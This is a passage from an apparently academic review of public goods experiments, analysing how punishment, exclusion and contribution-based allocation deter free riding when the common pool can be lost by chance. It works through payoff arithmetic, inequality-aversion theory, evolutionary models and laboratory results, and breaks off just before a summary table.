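# Punishment, exclusion and allocation as remedies for free riding when a shared resource can be lost by chance

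## The public goods game, free riding and the kinds of risk

The public goods game is a laboratory experiment on cooperation. Each member of a group receives some money and decides, without seeing what the others do, how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides the result equally among the members, including any who put in nothing. Economists and social psychologists use the game as a model of goods such as dams and street lamps, which people benefit from whether or not they paid for them. Free riding means contributing little or nothing while taking a share of what others provide.

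In a closely related game, players decide how much to take from an existing stock, such as a fishery, instead of how much to give. Mantilla (2018), in *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas*, points out that the payoffs also differ. A public pool benefits all members equally, whoever contributed to it, while users of a fishery gain in proportion to what they take out.

### One round in numbers

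A player's earnings in one round follow a short formula, which Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write in essentially this form:

π = y − g + aG

Here y is the endowment (the money each player starts the round with), g is the player's own contribution, and G is the sum of all contributions, including the player's own. The marginal per capita return (MPCR), a, is the amount each group member gets back from one token put into the pool. It equals the multiplier divided by the number of group members.

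In a game with four players, each player starts with 20 tokens, and the experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4. If all four players put in everything, the pool grows from 80 tokens to 128 and each player receives 32. If nobody puts in anything, each player keeps 20. If three players put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing, the pool grows from 60 tokens to 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors end the round with 24 tokens each, and the free rider, who also kept the original 20, ends it with 44.

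The table gives a player's earnings for every number of full contributors among the other three.

| Others who give all 20 tokens | Player gives 20 | Player gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, giving nothing earns a player 12 tokens more than giving all 20. Each token put in the pool returns only 0.4 to its owner, a loss of 0.6, so giving 20 tokens loses 12. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns the most whatever the others do. But the group gains 0.6 from each token given, because the pool turns it into 1.6. If all four players give nothing, they end up with 20 tokens each instead of the 32 they would have had by giving everything. Fehr and Gächter express this conflict as the condition 0 < a < 1 < na, where a is each player's return from a token in the pool and n is the number of players.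 The giver loses because a is below 1, and the group gains because na is above 1.

Repeating the game does not lead players to give if they care only about money and know which round is the last. None of them gives anything in the last round, so giving in the round before it cannot secure later cooperation, and nobody gives then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Real players, however, usually start with average contributions well above zero, which then tend to decline over the rounds (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers disagree about the cause. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* contrasts two explanations. Cooperative people may become disappointed when they learn that others give less than they had expected,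 or players may gradually learn which choice earns them more. A meta-analysis cited by Hausladen and colleagues gives the first explanation some support. It classed 61.3% of players as conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others contribute, and 19.2% as free riders. If disappointment drives the decline, a group's cooperation depends heavily on trust, meaning the expectation that others will contribute without being forced to.

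### Punishment, exclusion and allocation

Costly punishment means paying from one's own earnings to reduce another player's. Fehr and Gächter illustrate it with the American petrol queues of 1979, where drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed in, and someone shot a queue-jumper dead. A driver who starts such a fight bears the whole risk of injury, while everyone in the queue benefits from the order it restores.

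In the laboratory, punishment comes in a second stage, after the players have seen what each member contributed. In Fehr and Gächter's version, a player can assign up to ten points to any other member. Each point takes away 10% of the target's first-stage earnings, and the cost to the punisher rises from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. In the round with one free rider, if each of the three contributors spends 2 tokens to assign 2 points, the free rider loses 60% of 44 tokens and keeps 17.6, well below the 32 earned under full cooperation.

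But punishment leaves the contributors with 22 tokens each and the group with 83.6, barely more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment on this scale makes the group richer only if it raises contributions in later rounds, or if the threat alone is enough to raise them. Experimenters therefore measure both contributions and net earnings, which are what a group earns after subtracting the costs of punishing and being punished. Each contributor would also prefer that the other two did the punishing. Second-order free riding is benefiting from the cooperation that others' punishment secures without paying to punish. Most designs also allow antisocial punishment, which is aimed at people who contributed as much as or more than the punisher.

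Exclusion removes a member from the group or its benefits, or lets the others choose different partners. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities threw strike breakers out of football teams, bands and choirs, an example Fehr and Gächter cite. In the worked round, shutting the free rider out of the pool leaves that player with 20 tokens instead of 44. The others may gain, since 96 tokens divided three ways give them 32 each instead of 24. They gain only if one person's share reduces what is left for the rest, which is not the case with the light from a street lamp.

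An allocation rule determines how the pool is divided among members, and may leave that decision to one person. A farming village that once gave every household the same amount of irrigation water might instead divide it according to the days each household spent clearing the canal. In the worked round, dividing the pool in proportion to contributions would leave the free rider with 20 tokens and each contributor with 32, without anyone paying to punish.

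Other allocation rules put a person in charge of dividing the pool. *Who Saves us From Risk?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which one player, the agent, takes a share and the other three split the rest equally. The agent can be generous or greedy but cannot single out a free rider, so if this rule works, it must do so by some means other than deterrence.

### Where chance enters

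The game described so far involves no chance. Experimenters have added chance at several points, and a finding about chance at one point may not hold at another because the incentives differ. Many also follow the economist Frank Knight in using "risk" for chances with known probabilities and "uncertainty" for chances with unknown probabilities, as Levati and Morone (2009) explain in *Voluntary contributions with risky and uncertain marginal returns*.

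Some experiments make only the return on the pool random and leave the private account safe. An early one, which Levati and Morone attribute to Dickinson in 1998, gave groups of five either a fixed MPCR of 0.5 or an MPCR that was 0 with probability 0.3 and 0.714 with probability 0.7. The average MPCR is the same, but the random version gives a cautious player an added reason to keep tokens in the private account.

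The severity of the bad outcome also matters. In an earlier experiment by Levati and co-workers, pairs of players faced an MPCR of 0.4 or 1.1 with equal probability. At 0.4, a pair gets back only 0.8 tokens for each token it contributes, so contributing destroys money. At 1.1, contributing earns even a selfish player money. The game is a social dilemma on average but not in either outcome, so low contributions are hard to interpret as simple free riding. Levati and Morone used 0.6 and 0.9 instead, which makes the game a social dilemma in both outcomes.

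Zhang and colleagues return to a harsher loss, using a card draw that either triples the pool or halves it. If the four players in the worked round contributed everything and shared the pool equally, each would earn 60 tokens after a good draw and 10 after a bad one. The 10 tokens are half of the 20 each would have kept by not cooperating.

In other designs, chance affects the private account too, so players have nowhere safe to put their money. Vesely and Wengström, in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, gave groups of four a 25% chance of a good event and a 75% chance of a bad one. After a good event, a token in the private account paid 4 tokens to its owner, and a token in the pool paid 2 tokens to each member. After a bad event, neither paid anything. On average, a player's private incentive to keep the money is the same as in the ordinary game.

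In *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) gave each player a 2.5% chance of losing a fixed 40 points, regardless of how much the player had contributed. They point out that a loss from outside the game does not change the incentive to free ride.

That changes when contributions can avert the loss. In a collective-risk social dilemma, a group that misses a contribution target loses its remaining money with a given probability. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, kept the four players, the 20 tokens and the multiplier of 1.6, and added a random check with a 10% or 40% chance of occurring in each round, depending on the treatment. If a check occurred and the group had contributed fewer than 60 of its 80 tokens, every member lost everything earned up to then.

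Suppose the other three players have put in 45 tokens in the first round and the probability of a check is 40%. A fourth player who adds 15 reaches the target of 60 and earns 29 for certain. One who adds nothing earns 38 with a 40% chance of losing it all, which is worth 22.8 on average, so contributing is now in that player's own interest. If the others have put in nothing, no single player can reach 60, and contributing is again a waste. The players face a coordination problem as much as a temptation to free ride, so higher contributions in this game are weak evidence about how risk affects contributions in the ordinary game.

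Two further kinds of chance affect the remedies rather than the resource. In the first, players may have unreliable information about who contributed, so a generous member can look like a free rider. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni studied punishment under this condition in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*. In the second, everyone knows who contributed but the penalty is random. In *Risk and Retribution*, participants chose repeatedly between an institution that multiplied each sanction by three and one that multiplied it by a random factor between 0 and 6. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2021) argue in *The cost of noise* that human justice is always noisy in this way and that standard experiments have overlooked it. We can learn little from either kind of noise about how a flood or a failed harvest affects a group that knows who contributed and can punish accurately.

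Outside the laboratory, these risks occur together. Mantilla gives the example of countries reluctant to cut carbon emissions. They may expect other countries not to cooperate (social or strategic uncertainty), doubt that cuts would still make a difference (environmental uncertainty), or fear that others will use doubts about the climate as an excuse. An observer who sees only the reluctance cannot easily tell which of these is causing it, and that is a large part of the reason to run experiments. At least one experiment, reported in *Cooperation under risk and ambiguity* (Björk, Kocher and colleagues, 2016), suggests that uncertainty about other people overshadows uncertainty about nature.

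### Independent and correlated risk

Risk is independent when losses strike members separately, as when one family's hunt fails while the neighbours do well, and correlated when they strike the whole group at once, as when a storm wrecks everyone's boats. Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, added independent risk to a public goods game in villages on the Kamchatka Peninsula in Siberia, where people live partly by hunting, fishing and gathering. Players could share with one another afterwards.

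A common pool can work as insurance against independent risk, but not against correlated risk. Vesely and Wengström show this with their game. Suppose each of the four members puts 15 tokens into the pool and keeps 5, and the good event comes to only one member. The three unlucky members still earn 30 tokens each, all from the lucky member's contribution, and the lucky member earns 50. With independent draws, the members earn nothing only when all four are unlucky, which happens about 32% of the time. With correlated risk, where a single draw applies to the whole group, the same contributions bring each member 140 tokens with a probability of 25% and nothing with a probability of 75%. Average earnings are 35 tokens per member in both cases. A cautious player therefore has a reason to contribute under independent risk that is missing under correlated risk, even without any concern for the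 others.

Bilancini and colleagues add negatively correlated risk to the independent and positively correlated kinds. In their groups of 40, each member had a separate 2.5% chance of suffering the loss under independent risk, while under positively correlated risk there was a 2.5% chance that all 40 would suffer it together. Under negatively correlated risk, exactly one member, drawn at random, suffered it. The expected number of victims is one in every case, but the chance that a group has no victims is about 36% under independent risk, 97.5% under positively correlated risk and zero under negatively correlated risk.

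### The question for the evidence

Zhang and colleagues argue that risk changes the value of the remedies as well as the value of the pool. They say that risk damages trust between group members, that sanctions lower it further, and that a group that has just lost part of its resources has little left to spend on punishment. They offer this as a reason to try a generous distributor instead. Their three experiments had no treatment with punishment or exclusion, so the argument rests on earlier work, much of it on groups whose pool was safe. The argument could be right, and it can be tested by checking whether punishment, exclusion and allocation become less effective when chance can destroy the resource and, if so, whether loss of trust is the reason.

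## What theory predicts for each remedy when the pool can be lost

Simple arithmetic shows that random loss does not affect all three remedies equally. Suppose that in the earlier four-player game, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, chance destroys the whole pool with probability q after everyone has contributed. One draw decides for the whole group, everyone knows q in advance, and the tokens in private accounts are safe. The average MPCR falls from 0.4 to 0.4(1 − q).

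The calculations first assume that players are selfish and risk-neutral, meaning they want the highest average earnings for themselves and do not mind how much those earnings vary. Such players treat a partial loss like a less likely total loss, so a 50% chance of losing half the pool is the same to them as a 25% chance of losing all of it.

### The three remedies in numbers

A player who keeps 20 tokens instead of contributing them gives up an average return of 8(1 − q) tokens from the pool. The player therefore gains 20 − 8(1 − q) tokens by keeping them, which is 12 when the pool is safe and 14 when q is 0.25. A fine of the same size exactly cancels this gain, so random loss at q = 0.25 adds 2 tokens to the fine needed to deter free riding.

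That figure assumes that the others can fine the free rider whether or not the pool survives. But if the other three contributed everything and the pool is lost, the free rider has 20 tokens and they have none to pay for punishment, unless they saved some from earlier rounds. If they can impose the fine only when the pool survives, three times in four, it has to be 14 / 0.75, or about 18.7 tokens. In Fehr and Gächter's design, each punishment point takes 10% of the target's earnings, and three points are enough to deter free riding when the pool is safe. When q is 0.25, the group needs four, even if it can always afford them, because a point takes 4.4 of the free rider's 44 tokens if the pool survives but only 2 of 20 if it is lost.

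For exclusion, suppose an excluded player keeps the endowment of 20 tokens each round and cannot join another group. In a group where everyone contributes everything, each member earns 32(1 − q) tokens a round on average. Membership is therefore worth 32(1 − q) − 20 tokens a round, which falls from 12 to 4 as q rises from 0 to 0.25.

A group usually discovers free riding only after it has happened, so the free rider profits for one round before losing the benefits of membership. With a safe pool, the profit is 12 tokens and each later round outside costs 12, so one round of exclusion cancels it. When q is 0.25, the profit is 14 tokens and each round outside costs 4, so cancelling the profit takes four rounds. A player with three or fewer rounds left would earn more by free riding and accepting exclusion.

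If the group divides the pool in proportion to contributions, a player gets back an average of 1.6(1 − q) tokens for each token contributed. This return falls from 1.6 to 1.2 as q rises from 0 to 0.25. Because it stays above 1, a selfish player still contributes everything, whatever the others do.

| Probability that the pool is lost | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine that cancels the gain from giving nothing (tokens) | 12 | 14 | 15 |
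| Value of membership in a fully cooperative group (tokens per round) | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Return on one token under proportional shares (tokens) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Exclusion and proportional shares both stop working at a q of 0.375, because the pool then returns on average exactly what the members put in (1.6 × 0.625 = 1). Above that, the group earns more by not contributing, so the failure of these two remedies does little harm. A fine of a little over 15 tokens would still deter free riding, however, so punishment could keep people contributing even though they would lose tokens on average.

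Putting one player in charge of dividing the pool, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives selfish members no reason to contribute at any q. Even if that player splits the whole pool among the other three, each contributed token returns only 0.53 to its owner when the pool is safe, and 0.40 when q is 0.25.

### Cautious players and a safe private account

Most people dislike large risks. A common way to model this caution is to value earnings at their square root, so going from 0 to 10 tokens matters more than going from 30 to 40. For a player with these preferences, a 75% chance of 32 tokens is worth the same as 18 tokens for certain.

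At a q of 0.25, this player would rather keep 20 tokens outside the group than belong to one whose members all contribute everything. Exclusion stops being a threat once q passes about 0.21, well below 0.375. The fine needed to deter free riding also rises, from 14 tokens to about 17.6, if it applies whether or not the pool survives. Under proportional shares, the same player still contributes about 12 of the 20 tokens, because a small stake in a favourable gamble appeals even to a cautious person. Caution therefore reduces contributions under proportional shares but removes the threat of exclusion from a group that demands all 20 tokens. If the group asked for 12 tokens instead, the player would again prefer to belong.

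Levati and Morone report that Dickinson proved a more general result in 1998. If each additional token matters less to a player than the one before, that player would contribute less to a pool with a risky return than to one with a certain return and the same average. The argument depends on the private account being safe. Levati and Morone also mention a rival explanation, that players contribute less to risky pools because they become pessimistic. Pessimism about how much others will give amounts to a loss of trust. But caution lowers contributions even among players who trust each other completely, so a fall in contributions alone cannot show that trust has fallen.

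People may also be cautious about risks to others. Freundt and Lange (2019), in *On the Impact of Risky Private and Public Returns*, distinguish a contribution's return to the contributor from its return to the rest of the group, and let chance affect either. They predict that people cautious about their own earnings will give less when their own return is risky, and that people cautious about others' earnings will give less when the others' return is risky.

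In one of Freundt and Lange's treatments, the return to the contributor and the return to the other members are negatively correlated. The other members benefit if the project succeeds, but the contributor gets the tokens back only if it fails. Of the treatments in which chance affects both returns, Freundt and Lange expect this one to draw the most from people who are cautious about their own earnings. The refund is in effect an allocation rule for losses, and it removes the outcome that a cautious contributor fears most, which is losing the tokens on a project that fails.

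### Risk on both accounts

Caution has a different effect when the private account is also at risk. In Vesely and Wengström's game, for example, a token pays out only after a good event, returning 4 tokens if kept and 2 to every member if contributed.

A player who keeps all 20 tokens and has no group to rely on has a 25% chance of earning 80 and otherwise earns nothing. With square-root preferences, that gamble is worth as much as a certain 5 tokens. If all four members contribute everything and each has a separate draw, every member receives 40 tokens for each lucky member, which is worth as much as a certain 26 or so. If a single draw applies to the whole group, membership is worth 10. Exclusion from a cooperating group is therefore a much heavier penalty when losses strike members separately and the group insures them.

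But this insurance does not lead selfish players to contribute, however cautious they are, because all the protection comes from other players' tokens. A player's own tokens pay out only after that player's good event, and they then bring the player 4 tokens if kept and 2 if contributed. In *Risk and Cooperation*, Vesely and Wengström (2017) therefore expect purely selfish players to give nothing under independent or correlated risk. Risk sharing is a reason to contribute only for players who care about the others, or who expect their own contributions to keep the others contributing.

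The 2017 paper also suggests why correlated risk might raise contributions without providing any insurance. When money is uncertain, motives such as the satisfaction of giving or the wish to follow a social norm may matter more relative to money. Suppose, for example, that players have square-root preferences. In this game a contributed token costs its owner 2 tokens after a good event and nothing after a bad one. The average cost is the same as in the game without risk, but players bear it only when they are richer and a token matters less to them.

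### Who would pay to punish

In a game played once, selfish players would not punish free riders, however large the fine. By the time they can punish, the contributions have already been made, so spending tokens on a fine only makes the punisher poorer. Everyone can work this out in advance, so the threat of a fine deters no one and nobody contributes, whether or not the pool is at risk.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that the prediction changes if some players dislike inequality. A player's satisfaction in their theory is:

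U = x − [α / (n − 1)] × (total by which others are ahead) − [β / (n − 1)] × (total by which others are behind)

Here x is the player's own earnings, n is the number of players, α measures how much the player minds earning less than others, and β measures how much the player minds earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α. For a selfish player, α and β are both zero.

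A free rider earns more than the contributors. If each token spent on punishment takes more than one token from the free rider, the contributors can narrow the gap by punishing. Suppose each token spent takes away three. In the equilibrium that Fehr and Schmidt describe, three contributors facing one free rider each spend 2.5 tokens and together take away 22.5. The free rider falls from 44 tokens to 21.5, and the contributors fall from 24 to 21.5. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so the threat is enough to deter free riding.

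The punishers must also be willing to carry out the threat, and each of them will do so only if

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (m − 1)(α + β)]

where c is the cost of taking one token from the target and m is the number of players prepared to punish. With three such players, an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, the right-hand side is about 0.36, just above the cost of 0.33 in the example. One person acting alone would not punish at that price, however much that person minded being behind. At a lower price one can be enough. With an α of 4, for instance, the cost must be below about 0.27 per token.

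Without punishment, inequality aversion supports much less cooperation. In a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4, a single selfish player makes giving nothing the only equilibrium, because the others would rather keep their tokens than earn less than that player.

Random loss weakens this mechanism by making the potential punishers less willing to contribute. They contribute only if the MPCR and their β add up to at least 1. With a safe pool and an MPCR of 0.4, a β of 0.6 is enough. When q is 0.25, the average MPCR falls to 0.3 and they need a β of 0.7. Fehr and Schmidt estimated the distribution of β from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. They estimated that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and that nobody has a higher one. Their distribution is rough, with only three values of β, but if it were right,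 no one would enforce contributions in the risky game.

Even when enough players are willing to punish, the theory allows several equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contributions because this outcome is equal and makes everyone richest. At a q of 0.25, full contributions bring each player only 4 extra tokens on average instead of 12, so the argument is weaker.

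### Punishing a free rider after a loss that nobody caused

Suppose that three players contribute everything, one contributes nothing, and the pool disappears. The contributors end up with nothing and the free rider with 20 tokens. If the pool had survived, the contributors would have had 24 tokens each and the free rider 44. The gap is 20 tokens either way, since everyone receives the same amount from the pool. Players who dislike inequality therefore want to punish the free rider as much after a loss as they would have without one. But punishing as in the earlier example would cost each contributor 2.5 tokens, and they have none left from the round.

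Other theories hold that people punish bad intentions rather than unequal results. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Blount in which a random device made some of the offers in an ultimatum game. People still rejected some unequal offers from the device, but they accepted worse ones than they did from another player. Sebald (2010), in *Attribution and reciprocity*, extended a formal theory of reciprocity to games with moves of chance and used it to explain why people react very differently to identical outcomes depending on the part that chance played. Gago (2020), in *Reciprocity and Uncertainty*, studied a dictator game in which one player divides money and the other can punish, and found that an unkind intention was enough to provoke punishment whatever the outcome.

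The free rider chose to keep 20 tokens before chance destroyed the pool, so the intention was the same whether or not the pool survived. If people punish intentions, a loss should not reduce the punishment, but the known risk might. Keeping the tokens costs each of the others 8 tokens when the pool is safe but only 6 on average when q is 0.25, and the free rider may have acted from caution rather than greed. People who judge intentions in this way would punish less in a risky game than in a safe one, whatever the outcome of the draw.

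A different prediction follows if people punish free riders for the harm those free riders are responsible for. *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* is about responsibility for events that several people and chance cause together. In the example, the free rider's 20 tokens would have been destroyed with everyone else's had they been in the pool, so withholding them did no harm in the end. People who think this way would punish less after the pool was lost than after it survived.

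Experimenters can study motives by comparing how much players punish when the pool is lost with how much they punish when it survives in the same risky game. Equal punishment fits inequality aversion or a concern with intentions, while weaker punishment after a loss fits a concern with harm. The comparison works only if players can still afford to punish after a loss, for instance out of a separate budget. Otherwise, players who have too little money to punish could be mistaken for players who choose not to.

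Inequality aversion and a concern with intentions can predict different punishment when each member's share of the pool can be lost independently. If everyone contributed everything, a member whose share survives has 32 tokens and one whose share is lost has none. Inequality aversion, taken literally, implies that an unlucky member with savings might pay to reduce the earnings of a lucky one who did nothing wrong, if punishment is cheap enough. Someone who punishes only unkind choices would have no reason to do so.

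### Evolutionary models of punishment

Evolutionary models describe a population whose members tend to copy strategies that earn more, rather than players who reason about what others will do. Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026), in *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, use such a model to study punishment that occurs at random. Each member is either a cooperator or a defector and interacts with its neighbours on a network. A cooperator pays a cost c to provide a benefit b, and a defector pays and provides nothing.

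Punishment reduces defectors' earnings with probability p, and the reduction is larger for defectors who have more cooperators around them. Cooperators bear an extra cost for punishment whether or not it occurs, so only defectors' earnings are uncertain.

Each individual has a fixed attitude to risk between −1 (most cautious) and 1 (most risk-seeking). Suppose a defector earns 10 if it escapes punishment and 5 if it is punished, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A neutral observer values the defector's position at 7.5, the most cautious observer values it at 5, and the most risk-seeking at 10. At each step, one randomly chosen individual copies a neighbour and is slightly more likely to copy one whose position it values highly.

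Selection favours cooperation in this model if a single cooperator in a population of defectors has a better chance of eventually taking over than it would if everyone copied at random. In a population of N individuals who all interact with one another, Yu and colleagues show that this happens only if b/c exceeds a positive critical value. For values of p up to 0.5, the critical value is:

6(1 + Qp)(N − 1)² / [BN(N + 1)p(1 − A) − 6(N − 1)]

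Q is the extra cost of punishing, B is the severity of the punishment, and A is the average attitude to risk. If this formula gives a negative number, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. With 100 individuals, no extra cost, and both B and p at 0.5, the critical ratio is about 30 for a neutral population and about 13 for the most cautious one. Without punishment the formula gives −99, so selection never favours cooperation.

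Caution helps cooperation here because defectors face the risk of punishment. When chance can destroy the pool and the private account is safe, contributors face the risk of loss, so caution works against cooperation. The result is therefore not evidence that risk in general promotes cooperation. The critical ratios are also high. In the four-player game with a safe pool, contributing a token costs its owner 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, a ratio of 2.

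Yu and colleagues note that their model covers only interactions between pairs, not public goods games. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the group game in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*. They find that, without punishment, selection favours cooperation in a very large population only if the multiplier is larger than the number of players in a group. A multiplier of 1.6 in a group of four is far below that, and a chance of losing the pool lowers its average value further. When they add players who contribute and punish, those who contribute without punishing earn more than the punishers whenever there are defectors to punish. This is second-order free riding, which Yu and colleagues leave out by having every cooperator punish.

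In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), chance decides which cooperators punish in each group, and those chosen share a cost equal to the total fines they impose. When everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the population ends up with either full cooperation or none. It reaches full cooperation only if it starts with enough cooperators and the fine and the probability of punishing are large enough. In one set of simulations where players interacted only with neighbours on a grid, cooperators eliminated the defectors when each was chosen to punish half the time, but lost to them when every cooperator always punished. Choosing punishers by chance spreads the cost, so the cooperators who are not punishing at a given moment can resist the defectors.

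These models show which behaviour could spread under given rules of copying, but they are weak evidence about what people do. Selection "favours" cooperation in Yu and colleagues' sense even if a lone cooperator in a population of 100 takes over only slightly more than once in 100 attempts. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, each individual updates its strategy about 100 million times, whereas people in a laboratory play perhaps 10 or 20 rounds. The individuals in all three models copy others without forming expectations about them, so the models cannot represent trust or its loss after a disaster.

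## Experiments on random loss without any remedy

If risk damages trust between group members, as Zhang and colleagues think, people should also cooperate less under risk when no remedy is available. In 2009 Levati and Morone called this the prevailing view of risky returns, but experiments have given it mixed support. The results depend largely on what can be lost by chance and whether contributions can prevent the loss.

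### Only the pool at risk

In many games, people contribute less when the pool is risky and the private account is safe. Dickinson found this in 1998 with a pool that returned either nothing or 0.714 per token instead of a guaranteed 0.5. Individual players gave significantly less to the risky pool, but the difference was not significant when Dickinson compared groups.

Gangadharan and Nemes (2009) compared a guaranteed MPCR of 0.3 with one that was either 0 or 0.6. Some players knew that the two outcomes were equally likely, and others did not know the probabilities. Both groups contributed significantly less than players with a guaranteed return, and knowing the probabilities made no significant difference. In other treatments, where the pool was safe and the private account was risky, players put more into the pool. Simple caution could explain the shift away from the risky account in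 both cases, without any loss of trust, although Gangadharan and Nemes thought that players had become pessimistic.

Levati, Morone and Fiore (2009) found a much larger fall in contributions among pairs of players whose MPCR was either a certain 0.75 or a gamble between 0.4 and 1.1. Players gave an average of 78 of their 100 units with the certain return and 41 with the random one.

Levati and Morone suspected that the worse outcome, which leaves two full contributors with 80 units each instead of 100, was responsible. In their version, the MPCR is either 0.6 or 0.9, so full contributions earn each player 120 or 180 units. Their 144 students played in fixed pairs for ten rounds, and an animated bingo cage of red and blue balls determined the return. A third knew that half the balls were red, another third could see the balls moving but not count them, and the rest had a guaranteed return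 of 0.75.

Contributions averaged 70.2 units with the certain return, 68.8 with known probabilities and 65.5 with unknown ones, and none of the differences was significant. In the first three rounds, players who did not know the probabilities gave somewhat less than those with a certain return, but this gap was only weakly significant and later disappeared.

Levati and Morone attribute the difference from the earlier experiment to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In the earlier game, but not in theirs, a pair that cooperated could end up with less than it started with. They also argue that ordinary caution cannot explain the difference, since it should have lowered contributions in their game too.

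The argument against caution is weaker than it looks, because their random return varied much less than the earlier one, so caution predicts a much smaller fall. For a player who values earnings at their square root, full cooperation is worth 150 units with the certain return, about 148 with their random return and about 141 with the earlier one. Even 141 is far above the 100 units that a pair earns by giving nothing, so this degree of caution does not easily explain why contributions nearly halved.

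Théroude and Zylbersztejn (2020), in *Cooperation in a risky world*, also used a mild gamble. The MPCR was 0.4 in their ordinary game and either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability, in their two risky games. In one risky game a single draw applied to the whole group, and in the other each member had a separate draw. Players first made a one-off decision and then played ten rounds with the same partners. Risk had no systematic effect on contributions, though they were somewhat higher in the early rounds when one draw applied to everyone. With about 70 people in each treatment, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

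Freundt and Lange found that people gave less when the returns to the contributor and to the others were both risky and either independent or positively correlated. Contributions were more stable when the correlation was negative. When they separated the effects of the two risks, they found that players responded mainly to the risk to other people's return, which someone interested only in personal earnings would have ignored. Some of the fall in contributions therefore seems to come from reluctance to pay for a benefit that may never reach anyone.

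Bilancini and colleagues cite two more experiments with a risky pool and a safe private account. Cherry, Howe and Murphy (2015) found lower contributions under risk. Artinger and co-workers (2012) did too, except that when the bad outcome was very unlikely, people gave about as much as they did without risk.

### Both accounts at risk

In the risky treatments of Vesely and Wengström's game, all tokens, whether kept or contributed, pay out a quarter of the time. They ran the experiment in Vienna in 2016 with 160 participants in 40 fixed groups of four. In 17 groups each member had a separate draw, in 12 a single draw applied to the whole group, and 11 played without risk. The MPCR averaged 0.5 in every treatment. After ten rounds, the experimenters announced a second ten-round game that participants had not been told about. They paid participants for one randomly chosen round from each game.

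First-round contributions were similar with and without risk. Contributions then fell by nearly 0.8 tokens a round in the groups without risk but barely changed in the groups with risk. Based on the fitted trends, average contributions in the tenth round were about 3 of the 20 tokens without risk, 8 with a single draw and 9 with separate draws.

The groups with a single draw did less well in the second game. Their contributions fell by about 0.4 tokens a round, which was not significantly different from the fall of about 0.7 in the groups without risk. Contributions stayed roughly level in the groups with separate draws. Over all 20 rounds, players without risk gave about 3.2 tokens fewer than players with separate draws and about 2.8 fewer than players with a single draw.

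Risk sharing cannot explain most of this, because even when one draw decided for everyone, contributions were higher than in the ordinary game. In the last few rounds, though, contributions with separate draws rose above those with a single draw. Vesely and Wengström speculate that players with a single draw may have taken that long to realise that they could not share the risk.

Vesely and Wengström proposed in 2017 that social norms or the satisfaction of giving matter more under risk, but their later analysis did not support this. Participants' ratings of how socially appropriate it was to contribute various amounts did not predict how much people gave in any treatment. Players under risk matched the contributions of others no more closely than players without it. Neither attitudes to risk nor misunderstandings of the game explained the difference in contributions.

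Chance may also slow learning. In the ordinary game, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets 10 of them back and can see the loss every round. With a single draw, everyone earns nothing in three rounds out of four, whatever they gave, so most rounds provide no evidence that keeping money earns more. Players would then contribute as much at first as in the ordinary game but reduce their contributions more slowly, which is roughly what happened. If so, risk delayed free riding rather than making people more willing to cooperate. Vesely and Wengström tested players' understanding only once, after the last round, so they could not track learning during the game.

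The experiment was also fairly small, and Vesely and Wengström did not preregister it. They assigned treatments by session rather than by group and ran only seven sessions, so something peculiar to one session could have affected the comparison.

Bilancini and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 1,280 people online. Each had 60 points and decided once how many, up to 20, to put into a pool shared by 40 people. The MPCR was only 0.05. People without risk gave 11.8 points on average, and people who faced a 2.5% chance of losing 40 points gave slightly more, whether the risk was independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. None of the differences was significant, although the sample was large enough to detect a gap of about 1.8 points.

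This null result is solid, but the risk lowered each player's earnings by only one point on average and did not affect the return on the pool. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a rare background disaster does not change cooperation, but only weak evidence about a pool that may disappear. Because each player made a single decision, it also cannot show whether risk prevents cooperation from declining over repeated rounds. Vesely and Wengström point out that the first round of their own experiment alone would have given the same null result.

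### Losing together or separately

Corazzini and Sugden (2011) also put all of a player's earnings at risk, with a 67% chance of losing everything earned in each of 25 rounds. Players contributed more when all the members of a group kept or lost their earnings together than when each had a separate draw. In a third version, where one member kept their earnings and all the others lost theirs, players contributed the same amount as with separate draws. If players had contributed to insure one another, they should have contributed the most with separate draws.

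Zhang (2019), who is not the Zhang of the distributor experiments, also found more cooperation under a common risk than under separate ones. In that game, the chance of losing a round's earnings fell as the earnings rose. Neither experiment had a treatment without risk, so they compare kinds of risk but don't test whether risk itself raises or lowers contributions.

The advantage of a common fate does not appear in every experiment. Bilancini and colleagues found no difference between common and separate risks, and Vesely and Wengström found none over their experiment as a whole. Théroude and Zylbersztejn found only the brief early difference.

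### Why the results differ

The table lists seven of the experiments that compared a risky game with one without risk. In all seven, contributions could not prevent a loss.

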